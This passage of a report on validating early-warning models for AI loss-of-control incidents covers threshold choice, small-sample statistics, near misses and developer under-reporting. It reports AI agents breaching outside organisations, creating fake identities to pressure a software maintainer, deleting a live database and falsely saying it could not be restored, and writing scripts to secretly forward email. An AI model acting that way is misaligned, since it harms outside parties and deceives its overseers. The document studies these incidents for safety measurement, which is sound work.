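With 20 indicators, three windows, three severity cut-offs and two rules for combining linked incidents, a researcher has 360 analyses to choose from. If these behaved like 360 independent scores with no predictive value, the best would reach the invented model's 0.66 about 11% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a single score. In practice the analyses overlap, which lowers the 11%, but few researchers count how many they tried.

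Validators have wide discretion over which AI incidents to count. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or tests between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The executive's own tally, which adds other documented cases, is over 80. A validator could therefore defend a total of about 15, 30 or 80, and could check which one makes a model look best before choosing.

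Using an official definition reduces this freedom but does not remove it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US agencies published their definition of a control incident in mid-October 2026, when the summer's events were already public. The agencies had no early-warning model to make look good, so their definition is safer than one that a model's owner writes in the same month. But a validator who computes the results under several official definitions and then picks one is still choosing after the outcomes are known.

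### How much room the five warning levels leave

A definition published in advance can still leave the important decisions until later. The loss-of-control scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in February 2026 refers to seven "indicators", which are behaviours such as deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition. On August 6, after the summer's first disclosures, the Institute for Security and Technology rated three sets of incidents Level 2, or "medium".

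Two of them were the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's misconfigured tests. The other came from cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent there tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

The wording of the scale predates these events, but it supports at least four different grades:

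| Level | One condition in the February wording | What fits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations | All three sets of incidents began in tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production | Agents acted on real systems on a few occasions |
| 3, high | Two or more indicators in the same system or context | The institute linked the Hugging Face breach to two |
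| 4, severe | Three or more indicators in a single case | The institute linked the UK case to three |

Whether the incidents meet Level 1 depends on what "production" means. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, a legal commentary, stresses that none of them happened in ordinary commercial deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology counts the behaviour as having appeared in deployment because the agents reached real systems. Both readings are reasonable, and the February text does not specify which one applies.

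The criteria for Level 4 are ambiguous. They are widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, separated by semicolons with "and/or" at the end. The UK case falls short if it has to meet all four, because such incidents were not widespread, but it is "severe" if any one is enough. The conditions for Level 3 are on separate lines joined by "and/or", so two indicators in one system seem to be enough, and the August analysis does not explain why the Hugging Face breach stayed below that level.

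The institute's explanations add further tests. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the scale's creators says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That test would keep the summer's incidents below Level 4, but the rows for the two levels do not list reversibility as a condition. The August analysis says that incidents reach Level 2 when they move into production and converge on the same indicator. Under the February wording, either condition is enough, and the convergence must be among research findings rather than incidents.

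A regulator who had promised to act at Level 3 could have justified either acting or waiting, and could have chosen after seeing how much damage the agents had done. This is a problem for a validation, even though Level 2 may well be the most sensible grade.

The scale also has no past warnings to test. The February report gave no current level. In April, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) linked behaviour described in Mythos Preview's safety documentation to four rows of indicators but assigned no level. The August 6 grade came after the incidents, so it classifies them and cannot count as a prediction.

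The earlier level is ambiguous in the same way. The February report describes a coding assistant that in 2025 deleted a company's live database, created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect this pattern of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. If the case counts as an isolated production incident, the scale was at Level 2 before the summer and did not change when the breaches came. If it counts as a single case that combines three indicators with concealment and real harm, it could have put the scale at Level 4 on the day of publication. Under either reading, the scale would have given no new signal before July.

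The institute could make the scale testable with modest changes. It could define "production" and "isolated" (the latter, for example, as fewer than three incidents in twelve months) and replace each semicolon with "and" or "or". It could then publish a level on the first day of every quarter. Having two people grade the same evidence separately would show how much the level still depends on the grader's judgment.

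### Locking and registering the choices

The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold before the test and report the result at that threshold, however it turns out. Researchers can still examine other thresholds, provided the report keeps those results separate. *Beyond Modified Transudates* (2026) tested a laboratory index for feline infectious peritonitis at a threshold of 7.54, fixed beforehand. Sensitivity was 97.8% and specificity was 88.1%.

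They then searched for the best threshold as an exploratory step and found 6.30, which gave identical results. To test the search's stability, they repeated it on 3,000 random resamples of their data. The middle 95% of best thresholds ran from 3.62 to 17.42, while the same range for AUROC was only 0.924 to 0.990. The data were therefore enough to show that the index ranked samples well, but not to locate the best threshold. They add that the search does not validate the fixed threshold after the fact.

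Public registration lets outsiders check that the protocol was fixed in advance. The validator deposits a dated copy with an independent archive before computing any results, as Levis and colleagues did for their study of cut-offs. For an early-warning model, the deposit should contain the model itself or a digital fingerprint of its file, the inputs, the threshold, the warning window, the definition of an incident, the list of developers and the rules for borderline cases.

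Registration has important limits for AI incidents. A date stamp shows when somebody wrote a protocol but not what they knew at the time. Anyone who registers a test in November 2026 on incidents from that summer has already read about them in the news. A developer could also register several protocols and publicise only the one that succeeded, so readers should search the archive for the others. A vague protocol, however early its date, leaves as much room to choose the threshold afterwards as the February warning scale did.

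### Estimating performance when a search is unavoidable

Sometimes nobody can supply costs or a budget, and the past data have to provide the threshold. Nested cross-validation then gives a fairer estimate by keeping the incidents used for the search apart from those used for the score. For the invented dataset it could work as follows:

1. Divide the 20 developers into five groups of four, keeping all the quarters of a developer together.
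2. Set one group aside. On the other 16 developers, carry out the entire search for indicators, window and threshold, using a second round of cross-validation inside these 16 to compare the options.
3. Apply the winning rule to the four developers set aside, and record its alarms.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups, then build one table from all the recorded alarms.

The definition of an incident has to stay the same throughout, since otherwise the five groups would contribute different outcomes to the table.

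Simulations support the general approach. *A simulation study of cross validation* found that choosing the best cut-off for patients' survival overstated the relative risk between patients above and below it by about 10%, while cross-validation understated it by at most 5%. Leeflang and colleagues tested other corrections, such as fitting a smooth curve to the scores before choosing the cut-off. These reduced the bias but performed worse when their assumptions did not hold.

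With eight incidents, each group of four developers would contain fewer than two incidents on average, and some groups might contain none. The five searches could easily produce five different thresholds, so the final table would describe the search procedure rather than any rule that an inspector could use. The procedure also trains on some later quarters to predict earlier ones, which is impossible when issuing real warnings. Nor does it correct the bias from any decision that a researcher made by looking at all 20 developers beforehand, such as dropping an indicator that looked useless.

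A permutation test checks only whether the best result could be luck. The researcher shuffles the incidents among the developer-quarters, which breaks any real link with the scores, and repeats the whole search on the shuffled data. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the best result was at least as good as the real one. If the researcher kept the winning indicator and threshold fixed instead of repeating the search, the p-value would be much too small.

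Unlike the formula for 20 independent indicators, this test allows for indicators that overlap. But if some developers have repeated incidents and their scores change slowly, shuffling individual incidents makes lucky results look rarer than they are. The researcher can instead swap whole incident histories between developers, though this leaves few possible arrangements when incidents are concentrated in a few developers. If two of the 20 developers accounted for all eight incidents and had them in different quarters, there would be only 380 arrangements, and the p-value could never fall below about 0.003.

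The test also does not estimate how many incidents the model will catch in future. The p-value can be small even when the true sensitivity is far below the reported one.

### Publishing the full curve

Whatever the method, the report should show sensitivity and the false alarm rate at every threshold. Levis and colleagues ask for this because publishing results only for preferred thresholds distorts later meta-analyses. With eight incidents, the curve of sensitivity against false alarm rate has only eight upward steps, so it fits in a small table.

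A curve of the model's performance at every threshold shows whether the chosen threshold is exceptional. If sensitivity drops from 75% to 38% when the threshold moves slightly, the result depends on a few scores that happened to fall on the right side of it. A regulator who weighs missed incidents and false alarms differently from the researcher can also use the curve to find the performance at a more suitable threshold. The curve cannot correct the bias by itself, because a reader who looks for its highest point is again choosing a threshold after the outcomes are known, which the researcher avoided.

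### When changing the threshold is right

The regulator should update a locked threshold when the reasons for it change. In the invented example, a visit costs 1 unit and prevents 25 units of damage on average, which gives a cost-based threshold of 1/25, or 4%. If the cost of a visit doubled, the threshold would rise to 2/25, or 8%. The regulator can make this change without looking at which alarms were correct.

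A change in the base rate can also justify a new cut-off. Suppose better security halves the rate of serious incidents from 2% to 1% but doesn't change how the model ranks developers. The odds of an incident at each score then fall by about half, so a score of 0.10 now means a probability of roughly 5%. To keep acting at a true probability of 4%, the regulator would have to raise the cut-off on the old scores to about 0.08.

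It is hard to tell whether the base rate has changed. With 20 developers and a 2% rate, a year passes without a serious incident about 20% of the time, so one such year is weak evidence of improvement. A regulator would want other evidence, such as a new safeguard that every developer has adopted.

If a team lowers the threshold because the lower value would have caught last July's breach, that breach can no longer count as evidence that the new threshold is better. The change may still be an improvement, since a miss can reveal a real weakness. The same applies to a change made for good reasons by someone who has seen the outcomes, because nobody can establish afterwards how much that knowledge influenced the choice. Only incidents that occur after the change can test the new threshold, as in the forward tests described in a later section.

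Until then, the validator can keep the original result on record and run both thresholds on new quarters. Each change should have a date, a stated reason and a version number, and the incident count should restart at zero with each version. At the invented base rate, 20 developers produce about 1.6 serious incidents a year, so a regulator who adjusts the threshold after every miss will never have enough incidents to judge any version.

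## How much a few incidents can prove, and what near misses add

Fixing the threshold, the warning window and the definitions before the test prevents bias from hindsight, but chance still affects the result. With slightly different luck, the invented model could have caught four of the eight incidents, or all of them. A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result.

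### Intervals for the invented model

If a model catches six of eight incidents, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 35% to 97%. These limits are the true sensitivities at which that result would become surprising. At a true sensitivity of 35%, the model would catch six or more of the eight only 2.5% of the time, and at 97% it would catch six or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Invented data | Result | 95% interval |
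|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6/8 = 75% | 35% to 97% |
| Precision | 6/40 = 15% | 6% to 30% |
| Specificity | 358/392 = 91.3% | 88% to 94% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | about 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Observed incidents / expected incidents | 8/8 = 1.0 | about 0.5 to 2.0 |

Specificity has a narrow interval because it is estimated from 392 incident-free developer-quarters. The last row shows that the model's probabilities could be twice as high as they should be, or half as high, even though calibration looked perfect in the earlier table.

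Eight incidents are still enough to show that the invented model does better than chance. Placing the 40 alarms at random would catch six or more of the incidents only about once in 60,000 attempts. But a regulator could not tell from this data whether the model misses one incident in thirty or two in three.

A regulator can make some decisions despite the wide intervals. In the example with the 4% threshold, alarms are worth following up if precision is above that level, and the lower end of the interval for precision is 6%. If a correct alarm is worth only nine false ones, the threshold is 10%, which lies inside the interval, so the regulator can't be confident that the alarms are worth following up.

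Comparing two models on the same eight incidents is harder still. Only incidents that one model catches and the other misses help to separate them, and a standard two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six of these, all favouring the same model, to show a difference. The invented model misses only two, so the test could not show that a rival had better sensitivity even if the rival caught all eight.

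### How many incidents a validation needs

A validator can estimate the number of incidents needed from the expected sensitivity, s, and the acceptable margin of error, w:

incidents needed = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / w²

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 62 incidents, which would take about 39 years to collect at the invented dataset's rate of 1.6 a year. A margin of 5 points would require 246 incidents and about 154 years.

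Following more developers would shorten the wait. At the invented base rate, observing 62 incidents would take about 775 developer-years, or about eight years with 100 developers. However, most of the additional developers would be smaller and run less capable models, so the result might not apply to the 20 developers that the regulator cares about.

Precision takes less time to estimate because it depends on the number of alarms. Estimating a precision of 15% to within 10 percentage points takes about 49 alarms, and the invented model raises eight a year. After six years, the regulator would know fairly well how often an alarm is right, but would still know little about how many incidents happen without one.

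In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2016) drew samples of different sizes from a large set of patient records and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. At 1.6 incidents a year, collecting 100 would take more than 60 years.

Riley and colleagues (2021) replaced the single number with a calculation. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*, they have the researcher decide how precisely to estimate each of several measures, including the ratio of observed to expected events, the slope of the calibration curve, AUROC and net benefit. The largest of the resulting sample sizes is the one to use. For the ratio of observed to expected events, the approximate formula is:

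events needed = (1 − base rate) / (standard error of the log ratio)²

Suppose the validator of the invented model wants an interval of 0.8 to 1.25 around a ratio of 1. The standard error of the log ratio then has to be 0.114, which requires about 76 incidents, or 47 years of data. This calculation is more flexible than the rule of 100 events, but eight incidents are still too few.

A small test can still refute a strong claim. Suppose a company advertises a sensitivity of 90%, but its model catches only four of eight incidents. The claim is then hard to believe, because a model with 90% sensitivity would catch four or fewer only about 0.5% of the time.

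### When no incident has happened

A developer with no serious incidents may be safe or lucky. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) gave doctors a simple way to bound the risk in such cases, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from finding the probability p at which n trials without an event would happen only 5% of the time:

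(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In the invented dataset, a developer with no incidents in 20 quarters could have a quarterly risk as high as 3/20, or 15% (about 14% by exact calculation), which is about seven times the base rate. The model gave its lowest probability, 0.2%, to 200 developer-quarters, none of which had an incident. The upper limit for this group is 3/200, or 1.5%, so the true risk could be more than seven times the predicted one.

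The rule of three is too crude for very small samples. If a model caught all eight incidents, the rule would give an upper 95% confidence limit of 3/8, or 37.5%, for its miss rate. The exact limit is 31%, so even a perfect record on eight incidents is compatible with a sensitivity of 69%.

It also assumes that the developer fixed n beforehand. The limit is no longer reliable if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it looks good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a related quantity, the probability that the next session with an AI system will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. It starts from an idea that ecologists use to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. If many species have been seen exactly once,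 there are probably more to find.

The procedure updates an upper limit after each test session, and the limit holds with the stated confidence no matter when the developer stops testing. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter limits than a standard estimate, both with and without a correction for repeated checking. The uncorrected estimate is valid only at a single point fixed in advance.

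The basic method assumes that test sessions are independent random samples of how people will use the system, although Li and colleagues extend it to known differences between testing and use. It treats a trivial unfamiliar failure the same as a disastrous one. A limit of one in 10,000 sessions allows up to 100 sessions with unfamiliar failures in every million, so a developer could meet that limit and still have a serious incident soon after release.

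### Linked incidents

All these calculations treat incidents as independent. The protocol for the invented dataset requires combining breaches that share a root cause, which removes the most obvious links, but incidents at one developer can still be related because they involve the same people, safeguards and habits. Suppose the eight incidents came in four pairs, each at a different developer, and the model always caught or missed both incidents in a pair. The evidence would then amount to three catches out of four, and the interval for sensitivity would widen from 35–97% to 19–99%.

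When links are less tidy, statisticians often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To preserve links within developers, the validator draws 20 developers at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping each developer's quarters together. The validator then calculates the new sample's sensitivity and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

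The choice of what to resample can change the interval a lot. Suppose one developer had four of the eight incidents and the model caught all four, while four other developers had one each and the model caught two of those. Resampling developer-quarters gives an interval of about 40% to 100% for the share of incidents caught. Resampling developers gives 0% to 100%, because the developer with four incidents is missing from 36% of the samples, and in about 4% of samples the model missed every remaining incident.

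An interval of 0% to 100% means five developers with incidents are too few for the method. A simpler check is to leave out each developer in turn and recalculate. Without the developer that had four incidents, the model caught two of the four remaining incidents, which means much of its apparent success comes from flagging one developer with repeated incidents.

Resampling by developer does not account for causes that affect several developers in the same quarter, such as a flaw in a shared testing tool. As a second check, the validator can resample whole quarters and report the wider of the two intervals.

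### What a prior adds and hides

A Bayesian analysis combines the eight incidents with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the model's sensitivity before the test. A convenient kind of prior for proportions works like an imaginary record of earlier catches and misses, which the analyst adds to the real ones.

| Prior | Imaginary record | Estimated sensitivity after 6 of 8 | 95% interval |
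|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 catch, 1 miss | 70% | 40% to 93% |
| Optimistic | 16 catches, 4 misses | 79% | 62% to 91% |
| Sceptical | 4 catches, 16 misses | 36% | 19% to 54% |

A prior is useful when there is relevant evidence from elsewhere, such as a test of the same model in another country. It can also let estimates for developers with few incidents draw on data from other developers, so that one year without incidents does not produce an estimated risk of zero.

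The optimistic and sceptical intervals in the table do not overlap, although both analysts saw the same eight incidents. Each prior counts as much as 20 imaginary incidents, two and a half times the number of real ones. A reader who saw only "62% to 91%" would greatly overestimate how informative the test was.

A flat prior can be influential too. Applied to quarterly risk, it treats a risk of 90% as just as plausible as a risk of 1%. For the 200 developer-quarters without an incident, it gives an estimated risk of 0.5%, more than twice the model's prediction. Analysts should therefore register the prior before the test, state how many observed incidents it is equivalent to, and publish the result under at least one other prior to show whether the conclusion comes mostly from the prior.

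### Backtesting with a moving cut-off date

A backtest estimates how a model would have performed if someone had used it in the past. The validator chooses a cut-off date, builds the model from the information available by then, and compares its predictions with what happened in the following period. The validator then moves the cut-off forward and repeats the process. In the invented dataset, the model could first use eight quarters to predict quarter 9, then nine quarters to predict quarter 10, and so on up to quarter 20.

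Ordinary cross-validation lets a model learn from quarters later than the ones it is tested on. Training only on earlier quarters prevents this, but it leaves even fewer incidents for testing, because the first two years serve only for training. The other 12 quarters would contain about five incidents, and catching four of them would give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for the model's detection rate.

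Late reports are another reason to use a copy of the data as it stood on the cut-off date. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of its reporting lag, the time between an incident and the first published report of it. A validator who downloads today's database and keeps the incidents dated before 2024 will include some that nobody had reported when 2024 began. The validator also needs to wait after the outcome period ends before scoring the alarms, because a correct alarm will look false until someone reports the incident.

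Neither registration nor a moving cut-off can remove hindsight, because the model's designers may have chosen an input because they remember it from developers who had trouble. Forecasts with long horizons also overlap. Two three-year forecasts made a year apart share two years of outcomes, so they are not separate tests.

### The Apart Research forecast

The Apart Research hackathon team, which published its forecast in January 2026, ran a broadly similar backtest on incident counts. It fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, giving recent years more weight and allowing growth to change around 2021, where the team had noticed a marked rise. A second model forecast how the total would split between types of risk. The team predicted that recorded incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

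For the backtest, the team trained the model on earlier years, predicted the totals for 2022 to 2024 and compared them with a naive baseline that extended the recent average. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when the count surged. This is weak evidence of skill. An average of past years always lags behind a rising series, so a baseline that continued the recent growth rate would have been a fairer comparison. The team also built a change in growth into the model, and a forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had at most a year of evidence for that change.

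The team then used the backtest errors to tune the uncertainty settings so that its 90% ranges would match recent experience. That is a sensible way to build a forecast, but we can no longer use the same three years to test whether the ranges are right. Three years would have been a poor test even without the tuning. If the years are independent, ranges that are correct 90% of the time would contain all three totals 73% of the time, and ranges that are correct only half the time would still do so 12.5% of the time.

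A 6- to 11-fold rise over five years implies annual growth of 43% to 62%. The 55% increase that Stanford HAI reported for 2025 falls within this range, but the team had already used part of the 2025 data, so the total for 2026 will be the first full-year test.

If the forecast succeeds, it will help the people who read and classify incident reports plan their staffing. Chance variation is a minor problem for totals this large, since a yearly count of 233 would vary by only about 13% either way if incidents were independent. How people record incidents is a larger source of uncertainty. The team notes that a single person compiled half of the reports, so a change in that person's working hours could be mistaken for a change in AI safety.

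Counts also depend on which database is used. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the OECD's monitor, which covers hazards as well as incidents. The monitor reached 844 entries in one month of early 2024, while the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in the whole year. The paper projects monthly totals to 2030 in three scenarios, which range from a fall below current levels to more than 2,500 a month. Such a wide range can help with planning, but almost any outcome would fit one of the scenarios.

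Neither forecast provides much information about serious incidents. Ten more disasters would have raised the AI Incident Database's 2025 total of 362 by less than 3%, so a model could predict the total accurately and miss all ten.

### The case for near misses

Near misses may be numerous enough to give a more precise estimate of a model's sensitivity than serious incidents can. Suppose near misses occurred in 60 of the invented dataset's 392 incident-free developer-quarters, and the model raised an alarm in 24 of those 60. Its sensitivity for near misses would be 40%, with an interval of 28% to 53%. This interval is less than half as wide as the one for serious incidents.

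Other industries have found ways to learn from near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an Accident Sequence Precursor Program since 1979. When a pump fails or an operator discovers a fault, analysts enter the event into a detailed risk model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

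The programme weighs each event by how close it came to disaster, so one significant precursor can matter more than hundreds of minor ones. It can do this because engineers know how a plant's safety systems depend on one another and have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Anyone applying the method to AI agents would need similar figures for test environments, monitoring software and human approval, and would mostly have to guess them.

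Traffic researchers extrapolate from near misses instead. At a junction, a camera can measure the time between one car leaving a spot and another arriving there, and a gap of zero is a collision. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko fitted a statistical distribution to the shortest gaps at junctions with traffic lights and used it to estimate how often the gap would reach zero.

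Suppose a camera records 1,000 gaps shorter than two seconds, and the number halves each time the limit falls by a quarter of a second. The limit reaches zero after eight steps, so the researcher would expect 1,000/2⁸, or about four, collisions without having seen one. The estimate depends on the pattern continuing to zero. If drivers brake hard at half a second, the true number of collisions will be lower.

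The forecasts of rare model behaviour by Jones, Tong and colleagues, described in the first section, use a similar extrapolation. Those forecasts are based on a continuous quantity, the probability that a query produces the behaviour. There is no obvious equivalent measure of how close an agent came to breaking into another company.

### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

The best-known argument for counting minor events comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle and concluded that reducing the less serious accidents at the bottom would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

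In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. A campaign against slips and cut fingers may do nothing to prevent an explosion. BP's refinery in Texas City is the standard example. Its personal injury rate had been falling before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken that decline for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

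However, Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and reported that those with more low-severity injuries were more likely to have a fatal accident.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the triangle combines several claims. Manuele mainly disputes the fixed ratio and the idea that preventing minor accidents prevents serious ones in proportion. An early-warning model only requires that places with many near misses have more serious incidents later, as Yorio and Moore found for mines. That finding may not transfer to AI, where an agent that ignores a user's instruction to stop and an agent that attacks another company may not share a cause.

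### Near misses and test incidents at AI developers

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes a clear near miss that OpenAI disclosed on November 18, 2026. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. Nobody can calculate how close the agent came to causing harm without knowing why it stopped, whereas a nuclear analyst can make that calculation for a failed pump.

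Developers probably hold many more such cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. If even 1% were near misses, there would be hundreds to study, compared with eight serious incidents in the invented dataset. The companies would decide which cases to release, and this creates the reporting problems covered in the next section.

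Incidents in tests are another possible substitute, but their number depends on how much testing takes place. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by models to manipulate people. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. To compare the models, a validator would need to know how many runs each one had and whether the tasks were the same, because otherwise a developer that tests little would look safest.

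Counting near misses as part of the outcome also makes a model look better. In the invented dataset, counting the 24 alarms that coincided with a near miss as correct raises precision from 15% to 75%. But the base rate also rises, from 2% to 17%, so the alarms' advantage over random visits falls from 7.5-fold to 4.4-fold.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The largest public collection of minor AI incidents of this kind comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain how it works in *Scheming in the wild*. They look for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

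The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search found about 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the text and screenshots of the remaining posts and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

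Most of these incidents were near the bottom of the qualifying range. Three-quarters scored exactly 5, only one scored 8 and none scored 9. The one that scored 8 involved an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

The Observatory's count has the same problem with rare events as an early-warning model. Only 0.5% of the screened posts qualified. If the scoring model wrongly accepted 2 in every 1,000 irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 qualifying posts would be false positives. On a sample of 52 posts, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the model's scores agreed with those of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to measure such a small error rate. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant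 and the model had rejected every one, its error rate could still be almost 6% by the rule of three.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of screened posts rose only 1.7-fold. A constant error rate could not have produced such a rise, nor could growing discussion of scheming by itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that several new agent products came out during those months. The Observatory cannot separate the effects of heavier use, worse behaviour and better reporting, because it does not know how many conversations had no incident.

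The number of incidents fell after March, then rose again in July. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted by Hindustan Times, put the rate at 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7 and 10.5 a day during the earlier peak in March. So June must have averaged five or six a day, about half the March rate.

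The count was low just before the Hugging Face breach in July. The later surge could partly be a result of the breach, since news about rogue agents may have prompted people to post their own experiences. One breach is too little evidence to dismiss the count as a warning signal, but this one doesn't support using it.

All the incidents come from X posts by people who noticed something odd and recognised it as important. Eastern Eye notes that most of those recorded in 2026 came from software developers describing their work and that most caused no significant harm. The Observatory also tries to exclude experiments, but the Hugging Face breach and the other serious breaches of that summer began in companies' internal tests. So it would miss their precursors unless ordinary users saw similar behaviour.

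News coverage of the July figures also led to an OECD database entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which counts more than 300 of the Observatory's incidents as one incident.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that a rising rate of such behaviour could warn of worse to come, as near misses do in aviation. But the most damaging incidents in their data, such as deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service, might be due to misunderstood instructions or poor judgement rather than scheming. Manuele argued that in factories, too, the worst events may have different causes from the events people count.

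### What would show that near misses predict serious incidents

The most direct test of whether near misses predict serious incidents would compare near misses at each developer in one quarter with serious incidents in the next. The validator would also need to know how much each developer's systems are used and tested, because large companies will have more of both kinds of event. Near misses are informative only if including them makes predictions more accurate than using size alone.

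In a simple version, the validator divides the developer-quarters in half by their rate of near misses per unit of use. If near misses were irrelevant, each serious incident would be equally likely to follow a quarter from either half. There would then be only a 3.5% chance that seven or more of eight incidents followed quarters from the upper half, so that result would be reasonable evidence of a link. However, if the true share of incidents following upper-half quarters were 75%, only 37% of studies with eight incidents would produce that result. With 30 incidents, the chance of detecting the link would be about 90%, but at the invented rate they would take 19 years to collect. Several countries could shorten this by pooling records under one definition.

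A model trained on near misses also has to rank serious incidents well in later quarters. Good performance on new near misses is not enough, since the model might have learned only which developers have users who report more. Investigations can add evidence that statistics cannot. If they find that most serious incidents involved the same failed safeguard as earlier near misses, the link between the two is more believable, even with few cases.

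Whether reducing near misses also reduces serious incidents needs a separate test, as an example from medicine shows. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. A developer could similarly train its models to avoid the behaviour that monitors count as a near miss without making a serious breach any less likely.

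Until someone has run these tests, a validation report should give near-miss results in a separate table, along with the base rate of near misses and the number of developers they came from. The sensitivity for serious incidents remains six out of eight.

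## How developer-reported outcomes distort measured performance

The invented model's result of six out of eight covers only recorded incidents. For real AI developers, that record depends largely on what the companies notice, how they classify it and whom they tell. A model tested against it may be predicting which developers are candid or attract the most scrutiny, rather than which are likely to have a serious incident.

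### From incident to record

An incident usually has to pass through five steps before a validator can count it:

1. It happens.
2. The developer notices it.
3. The developer classifies it as something to report.
4. The developer reports it to a regulator, to the victims or to both.
5. The report becomes public.

Modest losses at each step between an incident and the public record compound into a large one. Suppose developers notice 80% of serious incidents, classify 80% of those as reportable, and report 90% of the reportable ones. If 85% of the reports become public, only 49% of serious incidents reach the public record (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85).

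A developer can report only the incidents it notices, and how many it notices depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that uncovered the company's breaches of three outside organisations. The review missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no further case as severe.

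Developers can't rely on victims to notice the incidents they miss themselves. Anthropic could reach two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. OpenAI, by contrast, learned of the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). If Hugging Face had been less watchful, the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer. Matias and Zhang add that developers who release their models for anyone to download have trouble observing incidents, since the models run on other people's computers. Such a developer can have no incidents on record because it was unable to observe them.

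Other incidents go unreported because of how they are classified. Gomez and colleagues discuss the sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Someone judging each image separately might rate the harm as moderate and report nothing, although the total harm was severe. The researchers also point out that a developer may see its model give dangerous help but not the harm that follows, because that harm happens outside its systems.

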